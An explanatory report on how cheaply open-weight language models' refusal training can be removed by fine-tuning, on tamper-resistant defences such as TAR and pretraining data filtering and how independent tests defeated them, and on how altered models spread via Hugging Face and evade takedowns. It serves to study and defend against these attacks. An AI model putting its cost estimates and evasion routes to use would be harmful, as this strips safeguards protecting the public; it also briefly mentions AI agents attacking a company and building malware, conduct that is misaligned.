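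The researchers tested hacking ability with puzzles from security competitions and five simulated networks. They concluded that across both fields the altered model was weaker than o3, which was below the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

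This is a better test than counting a released model's refusals, because it measures what an attacker might end up with. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. The researchers also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. As a result, the comparison may overstate how capable gpt-oss was relative to the others. gpt-oss may also have been only narrowly below High in biology, since OpenAI was already treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field.

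The study offers no reassurance about later models. Before its extra training, gpt-oss was well below expert level in hacking, while GLM-5.3 could already build exploits when Z.ai released it. Axios reported that Chinese companies were fine-tuning their open-weight models specifically to improve at such tasks. When a developer has already done that training, an attacker only has to remove the refusals, which is cheap.

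Some harmful abilities also take little compute to add. Training a model to imitate a company's emails for fraud is technically much the same task as training one to write discharge letters in the hospital's house style, which took 1.3 GPU-hours. The seven-figure budget applies to pushing a model towards expert ability in a difficult field, which most crime does not require.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards

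People can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions raised the share of harmful prompts it answered from about 5% to about 32%. For a small Llama 2-Chat model, the share rose from almost zero to about 16%.

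A likely reason is that ordinary training examples contain only requests followed by helpful answers, so the model gets no practice at refusing. The changes that improve it at the new task can also disturb the weights that produced its refusals. The effect was much weaker than that of deliberate removal. These models are also old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

The hospital could therefore end up with a model that writes good discharge letters but is also more willing to help staff misuse it. The hospital would notice only if it tested for this, which a small organisation may not know how to do. The accidental effect also makes deliberate removal of safety training harder to identify, because a model that refuses less than the original may have been fine-tuned by someone who only wanted better letters.

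### What the cost figures leave out

The published figures cover computing but not labour. If two engineers, each paid $100 an hour, spent two weeks on a model like GLM-5.3, their wages would come to $16,000, almost four times Anthropic's computing bill. A hobbyist may work for nothing but still has to know how to manage a very large model across many processors. The difference between 2,200 and 600 GPU-hours gives some idea of how much computing time experience can save, even for Anthropic's researchers, who were not beginners.

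The published figures also omit failed attempts. Researchers publish the methods that worked, so the minute that Volkov needed for the smallest Llama 3 model excludes the time he and others had spent developing the method. A less skilled person might pay for several runs that damage the model or fail to stop it from refusing. Someone also has to test the result, and for long tasks such as hacking a network, testing could take more computing than the alteration did.

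For a large model, running costs soon exceed the cost of removing the safeguards. GLM-5.3 needs an eight-H100 server, which rents for about $31 an hour at the median price. A practised team would spend $1,200 on removing the safeguards, the same as the cost of 38 hours on that server. Renting the server for a month would cost about $22,600, so *F* would be only 5% of the total in the formula for the cost of misuse, even for a group that did all the work alone.

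The $1,200 figure leaves out wages and failed attempts, so it is probably too low for most people who would try to remove the safety training themselves. But only whoever first alters the model pays those costs, because others can download the result.

### Whether consumer hardware was ever the obstacle

Consumer hardware doesn't seem to have been the limiting factor in any of these cases. The researchers who altered GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's computers. Altering the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took half an hour on one GPU, which anyone could rent for a few dollars. A home computer that can run an altered copy of a smaller model can usually make one too. GLM-5.3 is too large for nearly all home computers, and Vonk describes the remaining barrier as "a rental bill".

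The price rises of 2026 therefore did little to stop people from removing refusal training, because those who could no longer afford to buy a graphics card could still rent one.

Hardware prices matter more to someone who wants to alter a large model without leaving a record at a rental company. Eight H100s cost $200,000 to $280,000, excluding the server, which is at least 45 times Anthropic's rental bill for GLM-5.3. A well-funded group could afford that, but a smaller one would probably accept the risk of renting or wait for someone else's altered copy.

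In 2023, the models' limited abilities probably did more than hardware to limit the harm from removing safeguards. A 13-billion-parameter chatbot from that year could write abuse or a crude scam once it stopped refusing, but it couldn't find an unknown flaw in a browser. Removing safeguards was already cheap then, but by 2026 it could give an attacker a model that builds working exploits.

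## Safeguards built into the weights to withstand retraining

Fine-tuning can remove refusal training with little compute because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Researchers have tried two ways of building safeguards that are harder to remove. One is to modify the weights so that later fine-tuning fails. The other is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge even if it stops refusing. Filtering has held up better so far, but the largest attack in the best-known study of it would take only about a day and a half on a single consumer graphics card.

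### Training a model against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can do a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples). They did not consider attackers with a computing budget close to that of the original training, who could train an unprotected model of their own.

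The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard and then runs a long loop. In each round, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy now handles that material. It then changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Tracing exactly how a change in the original weights would carry through 64 steps of training is impractical, so the software works out which adjustment would make the attacked copy worse and applies that adjustment to the original. Each round also includes some training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. The procedure looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

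*a* × average over attacks of *D*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *R*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. *D* is low when the attacked model does badly on dangerous material, and *R* is low when the original model still does well on everything else. The constants *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts.

The choice of *D* mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with a measure that rewards the attacked model for spreading its guesses evenly over many possible next words, which eventually thwarted the simulated attacker through all 64 steps.

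TAR was tested on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but mostly harmless. Each has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It shows the percentage of correct answers, and the figures after attack are averages over 24 or 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

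| Field | No defence | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

After fine-tuning, the TAR model still scored close to guessing in all three fields, while the RMU model regained most of what had been suppressed. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a serious drawback for honest users. The averages also hide that TAR was less reliable against adapter training, the method someone with a home computer is most likely to use. And TAR did little to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR version and 73% against the ordinary model.

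### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mainly from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included extra scientific and instructional text. The models differed mainly in how much biology the team had removed from the training text.

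The filter has two stages. The first looks for 6,178 specialist terms that a language model extracted from papers related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The second stage is a small classifier trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. In the strict version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the last. A gentler version used the classifier in the last phase and discarded only 5.0% of documents there. Even when the team used both filter stages throughout training, filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

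Before testing, the team removed WMDP questions that a model could answer by guesswork. On the original biology questions, always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The team also ran a harder version of the test, in which they did not show the model the four options together but checked which one it assigned the highest likelihood.

| Test, % correct | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Gentler filter in last stage |
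|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Threat-related biology, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering hardly changed general abilities, whereas TAR damaged them. The tests of general ability might miss narrower losses, though. The word list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so the strict filter must also have removed a good deal of ordinary medical text.

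O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology. This was more steps than in any of the ten earlier studies they compared, and TAR's tests had used only 500. The filtered models resisted throughout, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a more than tenfold improvement over the best defences added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles how a finished model handles harmful topics internally. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its discharge letters would therefore be unlikely to undo the filtering safeguard by accident.

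The models were weak by the standards of 2025, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original biology questions, on which Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%. The questions also test recall of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm with biology. O'Brien and colleagues expect that better attacks than theirs exist.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

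Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the summary, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

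How much this weakens filtering depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model gives limited extra help to a person who already has the right document, or a search engine that finds it. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models, although they knew of no direct test in large models. If it is, filtering would still hinder a beginner who doesn't know which papers to look for, but it would hinder an expert much less.

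### What the largest attack would cost

The usual formula for training gives the computation in the largest *Deep Ignorance* attack:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 35 hours for this. The estimate is realistic, since the actual runs took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, or 34 GPU-hours. Full fine-tuning of a model this size needs about 110 GB of memory, too much for a consumer card. But half of the team's runs trained adapters, which would fit on an RTX 5090. Renting the card for 35 hours would cost about $25 at the November 2026 median price. Someone who already owned one would pay about $3.50 for electricity.

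The cost rises with the number of active parameters. Training GLM-5.3 on the same 305 million tokens would take about 200 GPU-hours, or roughly $800 at the median H100 rental price, compared with about $8,600 for Anthropic's removal of the model's refusals. The $800 estimate optimistically assumes that the processors would work as efficiently as in the smaller runs.

In this research, a "resistant" model is one that resists retraining more than earlier models did, and those resisted very little. The attack cost $25 and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's original training. It failed to restore the knowledge, so the cost of doing so is unknown but at least $25. However, an attacker could run the training ten times as long for $250. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run more, and that a few thousand extra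 steps cost very little.

They think the training data may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous data. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, although nobody knows how good the data would need to be. This would be a far more serious barrier than the cost of renting computing power. But an attacker would only have to pay it once, because a dataset that works on one filtered model can be reused on the next, and people can share it just as they share altered weights.

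Skill is another barrier, but it is probably shrinking. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, notes that a capable AI model can help with the engineering needed to get around a safeguard. That leaves mostly the expense as a barrier for the attacker.

### More thorough filtering

Later work has tried to raise that expense. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. For example, their filter could cut one sentence about food poisoning from a page about water-saving farms and keep the rest. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

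The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the ratio was about 30 rather than 7,000. Scores on two medical exams fell to near guessing, biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not fall. Restoring the model's grasp of medical text took 13 times as much fine-tuning as it did after RMU. Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry about filtering that a model must know about a danger to refuse to discuss it. When they trained their model to decline medical questions, it did so twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training. Recognising that a topic is unfamiliar seems to be enough for a model to refuse.

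A filter can remove only what someone has labelled, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes obtaining good labels at scale as a critical challenge. It explores an alternative in which training steers unwanted knowledge into particular parameters that the developer can later delete. In related work, this kind of method succeeded even when the labels caught only half of the harmful examples.

The newest proposal, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines filtering with active suppression. It filtered out medical documents, then used some of them once every 50 training steps to push the model away from medical knowledge. This did little damage to general ability, and undoing it in a model with a billion parameters took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size.

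In absolute terms, the difference is small. The filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens, and the suppressed model after 2.09 million. At 100 trillion operations per second, that takes about six seconds for the filtered model and just over two minutes for the suppressed one.

| Defence | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Time on one processor at 10¹⁴ operations per second | Result |
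|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 6 seconds | Undone |
| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 2 minutes | Undone |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | 35 hours | Resisted |

The two studies' results for filtering differ by a factor of thousands, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted their defence as undone once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A model can probably do that largely by picking up the articles' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which a model has to learn more or less one at a time. Even at the end of Glarou and Jaggi's longest attack, their suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model that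 was only filtered. Questions about facts are closer to what matters for misuse, so O'Brien and colleagues' result for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is more relevant. Nobody has yet tested suppression in a model as large as theirs.

### Tests by people who did not build the defence

The inventors of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, and independent testers have often defeated it more easily. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in December 2024) warned against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison partly because Qi and colleagues and another team had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. According to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, developers often report that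 their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in tests by other teams the best have lasted only several hundred steps.

Part of the problem was that every team used its own attacks and its own measures of harm. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. A defence can look strong because the tester chose poor settings for the attack, so the benchmark searches 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. It counts a result only if the model keeps at least 90% of its general-knowledge score, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker.

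In TamperBench, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with special defences, including TAR. These results don't count against filtering, because TamperBench measures whether a model refuses, and filtering is meant to leave a model without useful information to give.

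Attacks that involve no further training can also defeat these safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes tests of such attacks, which are well known and simpler than fine-tuning, on TAR and on SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general abilities. Before the attacks, harmful prompts mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Afterwards they succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and test. TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of prompts, the best attack worked 28% of the time against TAR and 73% against SEAM.

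Kuo and colleagues propose adding one of these simpler attacks to those a model faces during its safety training. This can be combined with existing defences and lowers the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%, but the higher rates remain high. They conclude that a safeguard will stay vulnerable as long as it changes the model's refusals without removing its harmful knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that withstanding harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for safeguards, because people who run a model themselves can often get what they want without changing its weights.

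Nobody can patch downloaded copies of a model, so a defence has to hold against every attack invented while the model is still worth using. This is a particular problem for methods like TAR, which prepare a model for attacks that its developer has thought of. Filtering the training data depends less on predicting the attack, because attacks can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired.

### Which dangers filtering suits

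Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of the training text, as in specialist biology. Few documents explain how to make a virus more infectious, and those details are hard to infer from general knowledge. A model trained without them is still useful to nearly everyone, though less so to a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could give trusted researchers access to a separate database of the missing material. Developers who publish weights can't distinguish between users in this way.

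Filtering is much less effective against a model's general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues examined 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained with and without toxic text. The model trained without it was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and was more vulnerable to some kinds of prompt. Abuse requires no rare knowledge, so removing a small set of documents can't prevent it. The same must be true of most fraud, since writing a dishonest business email takes the same skills as writing an ordinary one.

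Success can also depend on how broad the filtered topic is. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower scientific topics. OpenAI's attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was also ineffective. It is hard to say why, because developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it.

Hacking is the hardest case because attackers and defenders both have to find flaws in software. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. A developer could remove published attack code and tutorials, but a model that can read a large program and find the mistake in it already has much of the skill, and customers pay for coding models that can do this. TAR did bring Llama 3's score on hacking questions down to near guessing, but those questions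 test knowledge about hacking rather than the ability to break into a network.

Open models' recent gains in hacking ability also seem to have come more from practice during post-training than from pretraining text. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to post-training alone, so a stricter filter on the pretraining text would probably not have prevented them. Filtering is therefore poorly suited to hacking, the dangerous capability in which open-weight models have shown the clearest recent progress.

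### What developers have adopted

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared how eight large developers protect their models. It recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the weights released by seven of them: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The eighth, Anthropic, had not released any weights.

Little seems to have changed since. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. None of the protections Z.ai listed for GLM-5.3 in 2026 is designed to survive retraining by someone who has the weights.

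Filtering has made more progress, although the institute apparently didn't count it. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, increasingly filter their pretraining data. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a filter was thorough or superficial without attacking the finished model.

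Developers have understandable reasons not to adopt these safeguards. Few would accept a loss of 10 points in general knowledge, as with TAR, when rivals release a new model every few months. Filtering takes little computation, but a developer has to decide on it before pretraining begins. If it fails, the only real remedy is to train the model again, and training took about 15,600 GPU-hours even for the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. The benefit goes mostly to the public, and customers don't pay extra for a model with less knowledge of virology, so a developer who adopts such safeguards bears the expense alone unless the law makes them compulsory.

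Adoption by only a few developers would also achieve little, because an attacker can choose the capable model with the weakest protection. Unfiltered models that are already public will stay available, so even a perfectly filtered new model denies an attacker only its improvement over the best of them. For biology, that improvement could still be worth withholding if the developers of the most capable open-weight models all filtered their next generation, but a single strong unfiltered release would undo much of the benefit.

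## How altered models spread and what hosting sites can stop

Most people who use an altered model download a finished copy, usually from Hugging Face, rather than altering one themselves. They need only a computer that can run it. Hugging Face forbids models designed for hacking and has removed at least one, but it still hosts thousands of models with their safeguards stripped out, and copies of the files it deletes can remain available elsewhere. The evidence that altered and unguarded models cause harm is strong for sexual images and much weaker for hacking.

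### From the first upload to the user's computer

An altered model usually passes through several people. After a developer publishes the original weights, someone removes the model's refusals and uploads the result to a public page called a repository. Removing the refusals can cost as little as a few dollars for a mid-sized model. Others compress that copy to 4 bits, convert it for particular programs or merge it with other models, and upload their own versions. The final user picks a version that fits in memory and runs it in a free program, without doing any training.

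At 100 megabits per second, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about five minutes to download with 4-bit weights and 21 minutes with 16-bit weights. A 4-bit GLM-5.3 would take more than eight hours.

Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible and popular, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story. There is commercial interest too. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) mentions a company building a model that doesn't refuse requests. Anyone who charges for removing safeguards has to compete with free copies of altered models, so a paid service probably makes most sense for customers who want a private model altered or can't run a large one themselves.

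### The 2025 count of altered models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, made the first large count of these models. A program searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". It then discarded image generators, speech systems and other models that don't write text. On 9 September 2025, this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4% of the models on the site. Together they had at least 43 million downloads, compared with 38 million for one popular unaltered model.

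New altered models appeared fastest from the second half of 2024, with spurts after major open-weight releases. Growth later slowed, which Sokhansanj attributes to a shortage of notable new models to alter. Still, about two-fifths of the repositories in the study's breakdown by date and model family appeared after February 2025. The share based on Meta's Llama fell from 66% before March 2025 to 45% afterwards, while the share based on Alibaba's Qwen nearly doubled to 32%.

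Most uploaders seem to be individuals or small teams. One account, apparently run by a single person, had 1,593 repositories and more than 9 million downloads. The top five accounts supplied 61% of all tracked downloads, and the top twenty 86%. Several of the busiest accounts mainly convert models into more convenient formats.

Many of the models can run on consumer machines. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and 54% of the repositories contained files in GGUF, a format that lets a program split a model between a graphics card and the computer's ordinary memory. But repositories labelled as quantized received only about 10% of tracked downloads. Most downloads were of larger, mainly 16-bit files, though a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters still fits on a 24 GB card. Some of those downloads probably went to rented servers, which may download the file again each time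 they start.

Sokhansanj also gave harmful prompts to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones, and had another language model judge the answers. The altered models complied 74% of the time on average and the ordinary ones 19%. Model size made no clear difference to compliance. Rates among the altered models ranged from 35% to 96%, and the least compliant of them refused more often than one of the ordinary models did. A model advertised as unrestricted may therefore still refuse many harmful requests.

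The search covered only one site and relied on uploaders' own words, so it missed models hosted elsewhere and those whose uploaders didn't mention the alteration. It must also have included some models that nobody had altered to remove safeguards, since a term like "roleplay" can describe an ordinary storytelling model. One of the accounts with the most repositories has a name that suggests safety research. Because each format of the same altered model may have its own repository, the number of separate alterations is probably well below 8,608.

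Stokel-Walker's figure of more than 6,500 models for July 2026 covers only three tags, so it doesn't show a decline. The whole site grew from about two million models to more than three million over roughly the same period. Neither figure measures how many people use altered models, but both show that such models are easy to find.

### What a host can do

A hosting site controls which files it stores and how people find them. The table lists the main measures it can take and the simplest ways around them.

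| Measure | What the host does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Content rule | Forbids models made for harmful purposes | A description that leaves the purpose out |
| Takedown | Deletes a repository or suspends an account | Copies that users already have, or a new account |
| Gated access | Requires users to sign in and accept conditions | A throwaway account, or one user who shares the file |
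| Warning label or lower search ranking | Makes a model harder to find by chance | A direct link |
| Matching of known files | Blocks uploads identical to a banned file | Any change to the file |
| Testing of uploads | Runs each model on harmful requests | A separate adapter that removes the refusals later |

File matching computes a short fingerprint from a file and compares it with a list of known fingerprints. It is useful against exact copies, but changing a single weight out of 8 billion produces a different fingerprint, and so does converting the model from 16 bits per weight to 4. Reliably detecting an altered model therefore requires running it.

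A host could afford to test its models this way. Suppose it asks a model 100 harmful questions and allows 300 tokens for each answer. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can write up to about 209 tokens per second on an H100, so the test takes about two and a half minutes and costs around 16 cents at the median rent. Testing three million models of that size would cost roughly $500,000. Many models on Hugging Face are not language models, but some of the language models would cost much more to test. Deciding what to do with the results is harder, because a model that never refuses may belong to a criminal, a security researcher or someone studying how refusals work.

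### How Hugging Face applies its policy

Hugging Face's rules depend mostly on what a model is for. Its content policy, reproduced on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and attempts to spread or generate malicious code. The company may remove other models case by case, under a clause that ConductAtlas criticises for giving no criteria or process. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must act to reduce the risk of misuse before they publish, and can complain if the company removes their work. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that judging a model takes more analysis than judging fixed content such as a picture.

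Whether a site removes an altered model can depend on how the uploader describes it, because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for hacking. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, without those words in its name but with conditions that users must accept before downloading. The uploader says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The wording doesn't fully explain the company's decisions, because another altered GLM-5.3 stayed up even though its page said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

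Hugging Face has acted faster against files built to attack the people who download them. In November 2026, the security firm JFrog found an account that had posted fake models containing programs to steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That same month, an independent researcher scanned all 3.27 million public repositories and found five more with malicious files, two of them in models advertised as uncensored. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 2,428 downloads before the company disabled them. One person can therefore check the whole site for malware, which has no legitimate purpose in a model file, whereas people do have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

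Hugging Face itself had such a reason in 2026, when autonomous AI agents attacked the company. It turned to a Chinese open model because the safeguards on American closed models hindered its defence, Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders in the middle of an attack can't use tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue's business depends on open models, but Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who is uneasy about the free distribution of altered models, also accepts that these models help professionals investigate flaws.

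Experts disagree on whether such uses justify hosting these models. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), the developer of one removal tool says that most demand comes from legitimate research, while Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the technique of editing out refusals, wants a middle course that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the demand is legitimate, and download counts can't show it.

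In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises to keep the site open to models from every developer. Nvidia could easily pay for more moderation, and a company of its size has more to lose from a scandal or a lawsuit. But it also sells more processors when more people run their own models, so it has little commercial reason to be strict.

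### What happens to deleted models

The best-documented failure of takedowns involves Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, Civitai banned models that recreate real people's likenesses, and it deleted at least 50,000 of them. Using a list compiled by two University of Zurich researchers, 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Someone had evidently saved the files before Civitai deleted them, and one other host with different rules was enough to make them public again. Malware spreads in the same way. When Faisal's article appeared, one of the five malicious files was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

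Small files are particularly hard to suppress. Someone who removes a model's refusals with an adapter can share the adapter alone, because users can get the original model from its developer's page, which the host has no reason to take down. A 35-megabyte file, the size of the GPT-3 adapter, would download in three seconds and is small enough to send through many messaging apps. Whole models are harder to share, though people can still do so over BitTorrent.

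Takedowns can still reduce casual use. Most downloads come from a few accounts. If Hugging Face had suspended the top twenty in September 2025, it would have cut off the source of 86% of tracked downloads until other people uploaded the files again. Woodward distinguishes determined criminals, who could remove the safeguards themselves, from everyone else, who can get an altered model only because a large site offers it. Someone acting on impulse, or a teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate, may well give up if a search finds nothing.

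### Abuse images

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models, which Sokhansanj did not count. They generally have far fewer parameters than language models, so people more often run and alter them at home. Many can also cause harm without being altered. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing models on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nude pictures without the testers trying to get around a safeguard. The results included images of children, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents.

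Other models are made to target one person. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens on the site that were explicitly for making pornographic images of female celebrities, some of them teenagers. All of these models broke Hugging Face's content policy. Their file names made their purpose plain, so the company could have removed them just by enforcing its existing rules better.

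In its 2023 report *How AI Is Being Abused to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of these and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, where no one could detect it. Investigators learned of these images only because people shared them, so the count is a minimum for one forum in one month, not an estimate of the total.

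### Whether open models have caused serious cyberattacks

Evidence of harm from hacking is harder to interpret. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, some commentators predicted dire consequences if others obtained such a model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it "would be an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. GLM-5.3 then made similar abilities available to anyone who could run it.

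On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that these fears had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*, Lambert also noted that the public record mostly documents attacks involving closed models.

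Blanco replies that an attack can happen without anyone tracing it to a particular model. This matters especially when comparing open models with closed ones, whose providers can see and report misuse. Wright mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described several attempts to use Claude for work on biological and conventional weapons. Z.ai could not compile such a report about private copies of GLM-5.3, so most publicly reported misuse would involve closed models even if criminals used open ones just as often.

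A rough calculation suggests how much the lack of traced attacks can prove. Suppose that investigators publicly trace one in every 20 serious attacks to the model the attackers used. The chance that none of *k* attacks has come to light is then

0.95^*k*

which is 60% for ten attacks, 8% for 50 and less than 1% for 100. A clean public record would thus be unsurprising after ten attacks with GLM-5.3 but hard to explain after hundreds. The one-in-20 rate is only an assumption, and the true rate after a single month could be much lower, because investigations take time.

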